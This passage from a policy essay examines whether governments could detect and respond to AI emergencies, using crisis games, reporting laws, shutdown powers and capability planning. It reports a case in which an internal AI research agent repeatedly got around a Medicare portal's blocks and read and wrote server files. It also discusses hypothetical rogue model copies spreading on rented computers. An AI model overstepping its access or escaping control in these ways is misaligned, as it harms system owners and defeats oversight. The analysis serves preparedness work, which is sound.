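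The misleading advice may have prevented a nuclear war. Soviet forces in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, which Washington did not know about, and they might have used them after an American attack. A poor process can have a good result, just as the heart operation in Baron and Hershey's experiment could be a good decision even if it killed the patient.

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), Stephen Krasner objected that Allison made presidents look weaker than they are. A president appoints the main officials and can overrule them, so blaming the bureaucracy excuses the president too easily. This objection is fair for the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis, which had the president's full attention. It applies less to the months before, when agencies followed their routines and nobody senior was watching.

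AI incidents will often start in that quieter period. If someone reports the water-utility attack described earlier, a cybersecurity agency may tell the utilities to update their software, the police may open a criminal case, and the business ministry may call the developer. Each would be following a sensible routine, but nobody would have tested the model.

### Risks that a planning rule leaves out

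A written planning rule can exclude a danger before any official considers it. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment ranks emergencies by likelihood and impact so that departments know what to prepare for. The risk researchers Recchia and Belfield call Britain a world leader in assessing all its hazards together. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials think are less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

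Some cut-off is reasonable, because the list of unlikely disasters is endless and estimates of tiny probabilities are mostly guesswork. But this cut-off does not depend on how bad the disaster would be. An event with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing everyone in Britain would kill an average of about 690 people a year. The rule would exclude a slightly less likely event that would also kill everyone, but include a more likely one that might kill ten people.

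For AI, the two-year limit is probably the bigger problem. If officials expect AI-run attacks on water systems in three years, the risk won't enter the assessment for another year. If backup controls take four years to install, work started then would finish two years after the attacks were expected. The probability limit doesn't necessarily exclude AI, since some forecasts put its most serious dangers well above it. But experts disagree so widely about how soon such systems will arrive that two careful officials could put the same danger on opposite sides of either limit.

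Planners can identify a risk and still prepare badly if they describe it too narrowly. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The 2017 public version estimated that it could kill up to 750,000 people, but that a new infectious disease of another kind could kill up to 100. Ranking influenza first was defensible, as it had caused four pandemics since 1918, but planners wrongly treated it as representative of pandemics in general. Their plans assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so they dealt mainly with treating the sick and coping with the dead. They did not prepare Britain for COVID-19, which people without symptoms could pass on, or for the mass testing and contact tracing it required. The official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

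Britain has since added a separate check of what departments could do in an emergency, whatever the cause. AI planners could repeat the influenza mistake by preparing thoroughly for one vivid scenario, such as a chatbot helping a terrorist make a virus, and assuming the same preparations will work against AI agents that copy themselves between data centres.

### What happens in AI crisis games

Since no government has faced an AI catastrophe, researchers ask people to role-play one. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play AI companies and governments, including those of the United States and China, competing to build radically transformative AI. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Teams often negotiated international agreements, but competition strained these agreements, and unexpected crises could change a game's course.

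The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has run such games on a larger scale. Girven reports 52 sessions of nine crisis scenarios in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders among the players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of one scenario. In each, participants played the US president's top security advisers and had two hours to respond to a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Halfway through, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it.

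The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. Those who suspected China wanted measures that were incompatible with those favoured by players who suspected terrorists or a rogue AI system. For example, threatening China would make it harder to get its help in shutting down rogue agents on Chinese servers. Many players thought that by the second half an effective response might be nearly impossible, and said they would have needed a plan, backup systems and a way to analyse AI quickly in place before the attack.

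*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder simulated crisis, played by senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 in each session. The officials, playing cabinet members, faced criminals who were using an AI model for cyberattacks. In the scenario, their government had funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the officials lost what influence they had gained from dealing with a single company.

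Games like these are weak evidence of what a government would do. The designers decide what goes wrong and what the players know. Nobody's career or country is at risk, and one persuasive person can sway a group of fifteen. The sessions also have no comparison group. If the French officials had chosen to ban the model and the German officials had not, the cause might have been national policy, the facilitator or who spoke first.

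Games are better at exposing gaps. European officials who had no agreed threshold for an AI emergency in the game presumably have none at work either. But a designer can make players feel unprepared, so a gap is more convincing when it matches evidence from outside the game. The players' reliance on the developer's account does match, because governments get much of their information about frontier models from the companies that build them.

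### What is likely to hold for AI

None of the experiments tested officials on a decision about AI. The overconfidence finding is the most likely to apply to such decisions, because it appeared in all nineteen groups tested, among soldiers and civilians, and was even stronger for forecasts than for facts. It is also the most worrying finding when combined with RAND's cyberattack game. If the right response depends on who is to blame, an adviser who is "90% sure" that it was China could start a confrontation on evidence that deserves much less confidence. Asking advisers to give a probability for every suspect at once, instead of asking whether China did it, would make this mistake less likely.

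Acting on evidence is probably harder for AI than it was for the cities that failed to use their own trial results. Those cities had tested cheap letters that their staff had helped write and that lawyers and politicians had already approved. An AI safety measure may cost a powerful company money and require three ministries to cooperate. But the biggest US agencies published their AI plans in 2024 after the White House repeatedly asked for them, which fits the city employees' view that leaders' priorities matter most.

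The encouraging result from Brazil is harder to apply to frontier AI. The mayors heard a clear finding from several experiments on a policy that would benefit their own budgets. Officials who deal with frontier AI usually get a handful of tests, often from the company that wants to sell the model, on a version that will be out of date within months. A study could give AI officials the same safety report, randomly varying the number of tests and whether the report is attributed to the developer or a government laboratory. It could then ask them whether they would allow the release.

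## Could a government respond to an AI emergency in time?

Suppose a copy of a frontier developer's unreleased model is running on rented cloud computers without the developer's permission. Mengesha and colleagues use a case like this to show that planners can check whether a government is ready without predicting the future. They can ask who would detect the copy if it appeared today, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency turn the computers off. They also need to know how long each step would take, because the copy could do damage or spread to other machines in the meantime.

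The developer has the best chance of noticing the copy, since it keeps records of what its models do. The cloud company generally doesn't look inside its customers' programs, so it sees only a customer who, like most of its AI customers, pays the bills and uses a lot of computing power. A government has neither company's records, so it would probably hear about the copy from the developer or from somebody whose systems the copy had damaged.

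### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia in 2026 tested how well a government can respond to an AI emergency. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in California), an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into an Australian government website. Its task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The agent first tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health-insurance scheme.

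The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent got around the blocks. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese (*Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

No Australian agency seems to have noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company told Australia on 10 September, in an email sent at 2:42 a.m. to an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later, on Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. The following Tuesday, they confirmed that the portal had a weakness and told the national cybersecurity centre. The prime minister's office, Australia's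 AI Safety Institute and the officials who coordinate the response to major cyber incidents heard that Saturday, nine days after the email was sent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to a member of staff seeing it | 1.5 days |
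| From the email to confirmation of the weakness | 5 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days later. Even a perfect response in Canberra would have saved only those nine days. A law requiring prompt disclosure could have saved several weeks, but not the time before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. Shortening that time would have required OpenAI to watch its agents more closely or Services Australia to detect the intruder itself.

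The nine-day delay did little harm here because the break-in was over and, in Albanese's judgement, its direct effects were minor. The same delay could be disastrous if a copy of the AI were still running on rented computers. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that Australia's procedures for malicious cyberattacks were well designed and well tested, but weren't meant to recognise a new kind of incident such as this one. Officials were unsure how new it was, so they didn't consider early on what it meant for policy.

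That mistake is easy to understand. The email described a "security vulnerability", so the security team did what such teams normally do and competently checked and fixed the weakness. But the more important news was that a company's research agent had broken into a government system without anybody telling it to, and the people who needed to know that didn't hear it for another week.

On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. The case is a good test of detection and notification but offers little evidence about containment, because Australia had nothing left to contain.

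### How soon developers must report

Several governments now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents, though the rules differ in what they count as an incident.

| Place | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most advanced general-purpose models | Developers that signed the EU's code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
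| EU, high-risk products | Companies that provide them | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2026 |
| California | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| China | Network operators, for serious cybersecurity incidents | 1 to 4 hours | November 2025 |
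| UK | Nobody, for AI incidents as such | None | Not applicable |

The EU's code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they meet the AI Act's legal duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code's five-day category explicitly includes a model copying itself out of the developer's control, so it fits the case of the rented computers well.

California's law might not cover a copy that had quietly rented some computers and hurt nobody. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that Californian officials put even the attack on Hugging Face below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU about that attack.

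Deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident. If OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach on 12 August, a five-day limit would have required a report by 17 August, 24 days before the actual email. California's 15-day limit would have required one by 27 August, two weeks before the email. But these laws require companies to report to officials in Brussels or Sacramento, and a report would have helped Services Australia only if those officials passed it on.

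GovAI recommends extending the rules to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The extension to internal use matters more for the Medicare case, which involved an internal agent. But an agency that receives thousands of reports of near misses could overlook the serious one. Services Australia took a day and a half to find an important email in an inbox that it checked daily.

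Australia plans a regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that don't "rapidly" tell the government about cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the people capable of doing the work would come from.

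Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led an assessment of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* found fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in at most seven of them (fewer than 30%). The assessment used only public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

### Who would take charge, and under what law

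Once a government hears about the rented computers, somebody has to take charge. In Washington, the FBI could treat the copy as evidence of a computer crime, the cybersecurity agency could treat it as a threat to networks, and the Commerce Department could assign it to CAISSI. The president's Super Intelligence Force could claim it too. Each would have a reasonable case, and a day spent arguing would delay the response by a day. Britain has a similar problem at the planning stage. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's risk register treats AI as a slow, long-term risk instead of a possible sudden emergency, and that no department is responsible for working out what the government as a whole would need.

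The fastest shutdown wouldn't need a government order, because a cloud company can suspend a customer's account under its own terms of service. It might do so within an hour if the developer called with convincing evidence. Legal powers matter when the cloud company doubts the evidence, when the copy is using several companies' machines, or when the machines are abroad.

American presidents have strong emergency powers, but Congress wrote them for other kinds of emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions only to deal with a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, so it is a poor fit for an American model on American servers. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire-communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, but lawyers could dispute whether a data centre is such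 a facility. The export-control order that took two Anthropic models off the market in June worked because Anthropic controlled those models and could comply, but a developer can't switch off a copy running on someone else's computers.

A court warrant looks more promising. In early 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's email software to leave malicious programs on thousands of organisations' servers. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March. On 9 April a federal court in Texas let the FBI access hundreds of privately owned computers and delete the programs without first asking the owners. The FBI had left owners time to clean up their own machines, so the 38-day gap wasn't mainly due to the court. A judge can therefore probably act within a day if investigators can identify the computers and say what they intend to do to them.

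British ministers have fewer powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt an AI system's deployment among ten critical gaps in Britain's rules. As a last resort, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations about almost anything. They must show that the emergency threatens serious damage and that existing law can't deal with it in time, and Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days. No government has used this power, so an order to a data centre might be its first test. In October 2026 the government announced plans for legal changes and a new incident response for AI security threats (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

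The EU's AI Office has formal powers over developers, but a company could dispute whether the AI Act covers its unreleased model. The Act's definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. An order to the developer also wouldn't stop the rented computers, so national police would have to do that.

The longest delay could come if the machines are in another country. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that foreign governments' formal requests for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average. Friendly governments can move much faster by telephone, but only if the person who answers has the authority to act.

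As a rough estimate based on these cases, the emergency involving the rented computers could be over in a few hours if the developer notices at once, knows which cloud company is involved and is believed. If each stage went as it did in the Medicare case, the prime minister or president would hear about it after three months, and the lawyers would only then start work.

### Planning by capability

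Governments usually plan for emergencies by ranking them by likelihood and impact. Such a ranking can leave AI out, as Britain's cut-offs show. Capability-based planning instead starts from what a government would need to be able to do in many possible futures. Defence planners have used it since the early 2000s. Mengesha and colleagues adapted it for AI in 2026, using four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattack.

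The team first collected scenarios. For each kind of crisis, they chose three features with two possible values each, which gives eight combinations, and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. For loss of control, the features were whether the AI system is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has been improving itself. If several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the most severe. They used this method to get a varied set, because people who list scenarios freely tend to focus on their current worries. For example, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios that the US government used in the 2000s were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners derived from them.

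The drawback of using varied scenarios is that the method gives each one the same weight, so a far-fetched scenario counts as much as one that many experts expect. The team concedes that the choice of scenarios therefore acts as a hidden set of weights, but argues that explicit weights would bring back the forecasts it wanted to avoid.

The team then listed 65 capabilities, each an action paired with a target. Raters take one capability and one scenario and answer three yes-or-no questions:

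- Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable: could a generally competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Necessary: would the response fail without it, because nothing else could take its place?

They also score each action from 1 to 3 on effectiveness and on externalities. Effectiveness ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities are the harm the action itself does, ranging from only the money and effort spent to damage that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

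A government then picks a decision rule that suits its attitude to risk, and each capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it passes that rule. To illustrate with invented ratings, suppose that cutting off the computing power in the rented-computers case is applicable and necessary, with an effectiveness of 3 and externalities of 2, and that the scenario has the maximum severity of 3.

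| Decision rule | What a capability needs to pass | Cutting off the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Applicable, effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of at most 2 | Passes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness of 3, externalities of at most 2 | Passes |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness of at least 2, externalities of 1 | Fails, since other customers would lose their computers too |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2 | Passes |
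| Worst case | Necessary, effectiveness of at least 2, severity of 3 | Passes |

In the pilot, two kinds of coordination, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive actions. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a system already in use passed in 32%, the highest share. This makes sense because coordination helps in almost any crisis but seldom ends one. If a larger study finds the same pattern, governments could start on coordination before they agree on how much risk to accept.

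The second yes-or-no question tests whether a government could improvise, which the rankings don't measure. The team judged that all but one of the capabilities it rated would usually need preparation. The shortfall between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biology and 36% for cyberattack. Existing institutions probably explain the difference. Health agencies already know how to trace an outbreak and security agencies know how to isolate a hacked network, whoever or whatever caused it, but nobody has a comparable routine for finding a model that has left its developer's control.

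### When one gap is enough

The example of the rented computers suggests why some loss-of-control scenarios in the pilot needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once. Officials who can order a shutdown but can't find the copy will switch off the wrong machines. If they find it but can't reach the government of the country where half the machines are, those machines will keep running. And if they shut down every machine they know about but can't check for further copies, they may announce success too early.

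As with the six steps from a problem to a remedy, the chances multiply, so twelve tasks are harder to complete than six. A government with a 90% chance at each of twelve necessary tasks would manage all twelve only about 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), and making one of them certain would raise that to only 31%. If it can't do one of them at all, it will fail however well it does the other eleven. A ministry that spends its whole budget on the task it already does best may therefore gain almost nothing.

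The number 12 is much less reliable than this reasoning. Mengesha and colleagues rated the cases themselves and had time for only 13 of the 65 capabilities. Most of these scenarios have never happened, so the ratings are informed guesses. If the raters all believed that a rogue AI system would be very hard to stop, that one belief could have produced all twelve "necessary" ratings. Under the team's own ratings, though, 12 is a minimum for those scenarios, since some of the 52 unrated capabilities may also be necessary.

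Yes-or-no answers also leave out partial success. Switching off half the machines might slow the copy enough for the developer to find the rest, and a cloud company may voluntarily take steps the government can't order. So it's reasonable to accept that responding to a loss of control would require many things to go right at once, but not to treat 12 as a measurement. Other experts could check the figure with fairly little effort by rating the same scenarios without seeing the first team's answers.

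*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Everett Smith and colleagues, had already raised a similar concern using different methods. It examined whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: an AI system escaping human control, foreign actors stealing a powerful model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It found gaps and recommended ways to fill them. Mengesha and colleagues describe the study as covering a single kind of threat, which understates its scope. However, it doesn't sample scenarios systematically or rate capabilities individually. Its account of the government is also out of date, because it appeared before Trump revoked Biden's order and changed the US testing body's name and purpose.

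*The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning* (2025), by RAND researchers Boudreaux, Vermeer and colleagues, argues that governments and developers should plan in advance how to respond to a loss of control over AI, and outlines what a plan would contain. It covers this danger in more depth than the capability study does, but a government that followed only RAND's outline could be unready for the other three kinds of crisis.

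*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), also by Vermeer, considers three last resorts if the early response fails and an AI system has spread around the world: nuclear explosions high above the Earth to disable electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised software to hunt the system down. None looks dependable, and the first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect, while suspending one customer's account on the first day would do almost no harm by comparison.

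## Does a more capable state make AI safer?

Most government failures in AI oversight have happened because governments lacked something specific, such as technical staff, a legal power or someone to check an inbox. More capacity therefore seems obviously good.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends few restrictions on AI now but almost unlimited spending on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. It argues that AI that transforms society may arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules would suit it. Winter and Bullock expect governments to oversee the technology to some extent in any case, because it has large military uses, but institutions that can do this well take years to build. They conclude that an unprepared government is likely to regulate late, and either too harshly or incompetently.

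They prefer this to writing detailed rules early because governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, but its rules were about tape recorders, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. A team of experts could have shifted its attention to computers.

Winter and Bullock argue that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would still be worth its cost, given what is at stake. That holds if the worst outcome is wasted money. But suppose a measure has a 5% chance of making AI safer and a 4% chance of making it more dangerous by the same amount. The risk of harm cuts the expected benefit by four fifths. If that risk rises to 6%, the expected effect is harmful and the government should not fund the measure. Greater state capacity could do harm in at least three ways: it could speed up AI, hide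 failures, or help a government abuse its own citizens.

### Capacity can speed up AI

Governments want AI for economic growth and military strength, so they build capacity to develop it as well as to control it. *Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (Wang, 2025) compares the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, and finds that leaders invested more when they saw stronger international rivalry. They invested in the state's ability to raise money and data, direct industry, provide research networks and training, and gather information about the technology.

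Some of these abilities serve both purposes. A register of large data centres would help officials find a model running without permission on rented computers. It would also help them steer chips to a favoured national company.

Wang chose four countries that had all built up capacity, so the comparison can't show whether countries that felt no rivalry would have done the same. The comparison also covers strategies and new institutions, which may not speed up AI development. American companies pay for most frontier AI themselves, so a better-run ministry probably affects the pace of development less in the United States than in a country where the state buys the computers.

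Safety depends on whether oversight is ready before the dangerous system is, so the goal of "more capacity" can't be judged without knowing which kind. Suppose a government needs six years to prepare for a system it expects in seven. If broad investment in science and computing cuts the preparation to four years but brings the system forward to three, the government goes from being ready a year early to a year late. If it spends the money on model testers instead, preparation might still fall to four years while the system stays about seven years away, which would leave the government ready about three years early.

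### Do capable governments hide their failures?

In 1380 the first Ming emperor of China abolished the post of chief minister to keep power for himself, which left him with more paperwork than one person could read. Secretaries came to attach a draft reply to each document. Later emperors usually approved these drafts, so the secretaries made many of the decisions that were formally the emperor's. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that AI systems that rank documents and draft decisions could do the same to modern officials. A smooth digital administration might also absorb complaints so well that the public never learns of its failures.

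Niu looks for signs of this in ten unnamed advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which collects failures and controversies from news and other public sources. Niu measures capacity using two parts of the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, one that rates a government's online services and one that rates education. Data on the share of workers with AI skills come from LinkedIn.

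The regressions compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between countries, such as language and legal tradition. They also allow for a steady trend over the years and predict each year's outcome from the previous year's capacity.

| Outcome | Measure of capacity | Coefficient (standard error) | Significance | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI talent (logarithm) | Education | 0.492 (0.261) | p < 0.10 | 10 countries, 80 observations |
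| Any recorded incident that year, linear model | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | p < 0.10 | 10 countries, 80 observations |
| Any recorded incident that year, logit model | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | p < 0.05 | 6 countries, 48 observations |
| Incidents per million people (logarithm) | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | Not significant | 10 countries, 80 observations |

In the linear model, the chance of any recorded incident is about 10 percentage points lower with a 0.1 rise in the online-services score, which runs from 0 to 1. In the logit model, the odds are nearly 50% lower with the same rise. Better education is associated with more AI talent, which gives a little support to the worry that state capacity speeds up AI.

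These results are weak. A p-value below 0.10 means that, if there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong less than one time in ten, and many journals expect less than one in twenty. The logit result barely passes that stricter test, and only after the model drops four countries that had an incident every year or never had one. Standard errors also tend to be too small with so few countries. The linear model's 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to 0.1, so a 0.1 rise in the score could go with anything from a 21-percentage-point fall in the chance of an incident to a 1-point rise. Niu reasonably calls the exercise a "plausibility probe" and treats its statistics as suggestive.

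The measurements have problems too. The UN publishes its index every two years, so the 80 observations contain only about 40 separate readings of online services. A year with one incident counts the same as a year with fifty. The last regression uses all 80 observations, so it must include years without incidents, although Niu describes it as covering incidents once they have become visible. It therefore can't show whether digital capacity affects the number of incidents once at least one has come to light.

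A larger problem is that the database includes failures of self-driving cars, chatbots and other private products. Niu's theory explains how a ministry could absorb complaints about its own systems, but not why a better government website would reduce news reports of car crashes. A fairer test would count only failures of government AI.

Even a strong result wouldn't show that capable governments have fewer failures, because a country that is more secretive about its failures can look just as safe in the database. Suppose a country has 20 AI failures a year, each with a 5% chance of reaching the database. The chance that at least one is recorded is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If better administration cuts the failures to 8, that chance falls to about 34%. If there are still 20 failures but secrecy cuts each one's chance of being recorded to 2%, it falls to about 33%.

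Niu suspects secrecy, or at least smooth handling, and points to two countries with very high UN scores. Australia's automated "Robodebt" scheme wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The Dutch tax authority treated innocent parents as fraudsters, partly because an algorithm counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. These cases show that a highly digital government can do serious harm for years. But they are well known because they became scandals, so they can't show how many less publicized systems are harmful. Robodebt's failures weren't secret for long, either. Journalists were reporting false debts within months of its full launch in 2016, but ministers didn't correct the mistake and kept the scheme going until 2019.

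A weak government can also have few or no recorded incidents, because it may fail to notice them. No Australian agency had noticed the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it. A country that introduces a good reporting law will probably record more incidents.

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways legislators can oversee an agency. They can wait for "fire alarms", which are complaints from citizens and the press, or use "police patrols", which are inspections carried out whether or not anyone has complained. If capable administrations dampen complaints, they need more patrols. For example, inspectors could pick 200 of a ministry's AI-assisted decisions at random each year and redo them by hand, which would give an error rate that doesn't depend on who complained.

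### What country rankings measure

Researchers who want to know whether capable states handle AI better usually need a number for capacity, and the available numbers measure something else.

| Index | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| World Bank, Government Effectiveness | Opinions of experts, businesses and households about public services, the civil service and policymaking |
| UN, E-Government Development Index | Online services, telecoms and education |
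| Oxford Insights, Government AI Readiness Index | How prepared a government is to use AI in public services, including its strategy, data and the local technology industry |

These are reasonable measures of how well a government works day to day, but they don't cover how long an agency would take to reach a cloud company at night, or whether a minister could legally order a model offline. A country can also have a high average score but lack the one ability without which its response would fail. And a country that uses AI throughout its public services scores well for readiness, although it has more to lose when a popular model goes wrong. The United States came first in the Oxford ranking in 2024, yet its national AI testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year.

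Even an index designed for disasters can mislead. The 2019 Global Health Security Index rated 195 countries on their preparation for epidemics and ranked the United States first and Britain second, but both then had high death rates from COVID-19. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in *BMJ Global Health* that higher scores were associated with fewer deaths after adjusting for age and unreported deaths, although the United States still did worse than its score suggested. The index therefore had some value, but poor reporting of deaths had hidden it. Researchers could use excess deaths to correct for that underreporting, but AI researchers have no equivalent measure for correcting their incident counts.

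### The narrow corridor

A state that can stop a dangerous AI system can also use AI against its citizens. In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong. Acemoglu told MIT News that the conflict between the two has to be balanced.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn this into a mathematical model. An elite builds up the state's capacity, which pays for roads and courts but also helps control the population. Citizens build up their own capacity to organise, vote, strike and protest. Both kinds get cheaper to extend once a side has enough of it, so an early lead tends to grow. The contest can settle in three ways:

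- If the elite starts well ahead, it comes to dominate and the result is a despotic state, such as early modern Prussia.
- If society starts well ahead, very little state develops, as in Montenegro before the twentieth century.
- If the two are evenly matched, each keeps building to keep up with the other. The result is an inclusive state, such as Switzerland.

In the model, the inclusive state ends up with the most capacity, because an elite that has already won control has less reason to keep investing in it. The model also implies that the same boost to the state may lift a weak state into the corridor or push an evenly balanced one out of it into despotism. For example, an AI system that detects tax evasion might help a government that can barely pay its teachers, but it could also help another government find out who funds the opposition.

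Bullock and colleagues apply the idea to AI with human-level abilities. (The lead author is Justin Bullock, not the Charlie Bullock who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*.) One danger of an overpowering state is perfect enforcement. Many laws are tolerable because the police can't catch every offence and can overlook harmless ones. In 2022 Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Software that monitors every street camera could hold people to the same standard. A government that disliked a protest could then fine everyone who jaywalked on the way there.

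The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes how AI could severely weaken the US government. In its scenario, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and agencies can check only a small part of what they regulate. People turn to private firms for security and schooling. By the 2040s, a group of engineers is ready to switch on a system far more powerful than any before it, and no authority is left to stop them.

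That scenario is only one possible future, and it assumes that the largest models will be easy to control, which looks doubtful now that UK AISI finds models becoming harder to monitor. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the scenario's dates. If companies and criminals adopt AI much faster than agencies do, a government can become less capable relative to what it oversees even if it keeps all its staff.

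Catalyst's *Book Review*, on the 2019 book, objects that the corridor is inherently unsustainable. Acemoglu and Robinson would agree that staying in it takes constant effort, and AI could make that harder. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work helped democracy because workers could organise in large numbers and were hard to suppress. If AI replaces many workers, strikes will have less force, and a government with automated police will depend less on the public's cooperation.

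### Would governments regulate AI badly?

Public-choice economists assume that politicians and officials, like everyone else, mostly pursue their own interests. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, uses this assumption to argue against giving governments more control over AI. Most victims of a global catastrophe would live in other countries, and much of the harm would come after the next election, so politicians have little reason to prevent it. They have strong reasons to protect organised groups such as copyright holders, and to race other countries for military AI. Tabarrok cites nuclear technology as a precedent, because governments held back civilian power stations but built thousands of bombs.

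Tabarrok also warns that campaigners can come to regret the laws they win. The US environmental movement won the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970 and makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. These studies now delay clean energy. Tabarrok says that oil, gas and highways have exemptions that solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail lack, and that the paperwork hurts a start-up making fuel from sunlight much more than Shell. Many AI safety proposals would likewise require developers to get a permit.

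The comparison is a little oversimplified. Congress exempted some oil and gas wells on federal land from full NEPA review in 2005, but large highway projects still go through it. NEPA also requires agencies to study harm without requiring them to prevent it. An AI law with the same design might produce thousands of pages of analysis and still allow a dangerous model to be released, whereas a law that made release depend on passing a test would block models that failed. Still, Tabarrok is right that a bad process can last. Congress didn't set page limits and deadlines for NEPA reviews until 2023.

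Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied under Tabarrok's post that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but expect an unregulated race to go worse. He doesn't want more regulation in general, but would at least require companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. Such a rule needs few judgements from officials, so lobbyists have less to distort. Tabarrok answered that even a specific campaign spreads fear of AI, which other groups can use to support worse policies.

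Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, distrusted the argument that regulation is worth trying because the alternative is worse. People who think disaster is nearly certain may accept almost any intervention, but those who put the chance at 10% have much more to lose from a bad one. Ngo thought strict regulation could cause a catastrophe, either because it led to totalitarianism or because governments proved worse than companies at making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Kokotajlo replied that the same objection would count against operating on a patient who would probably die otherwise.

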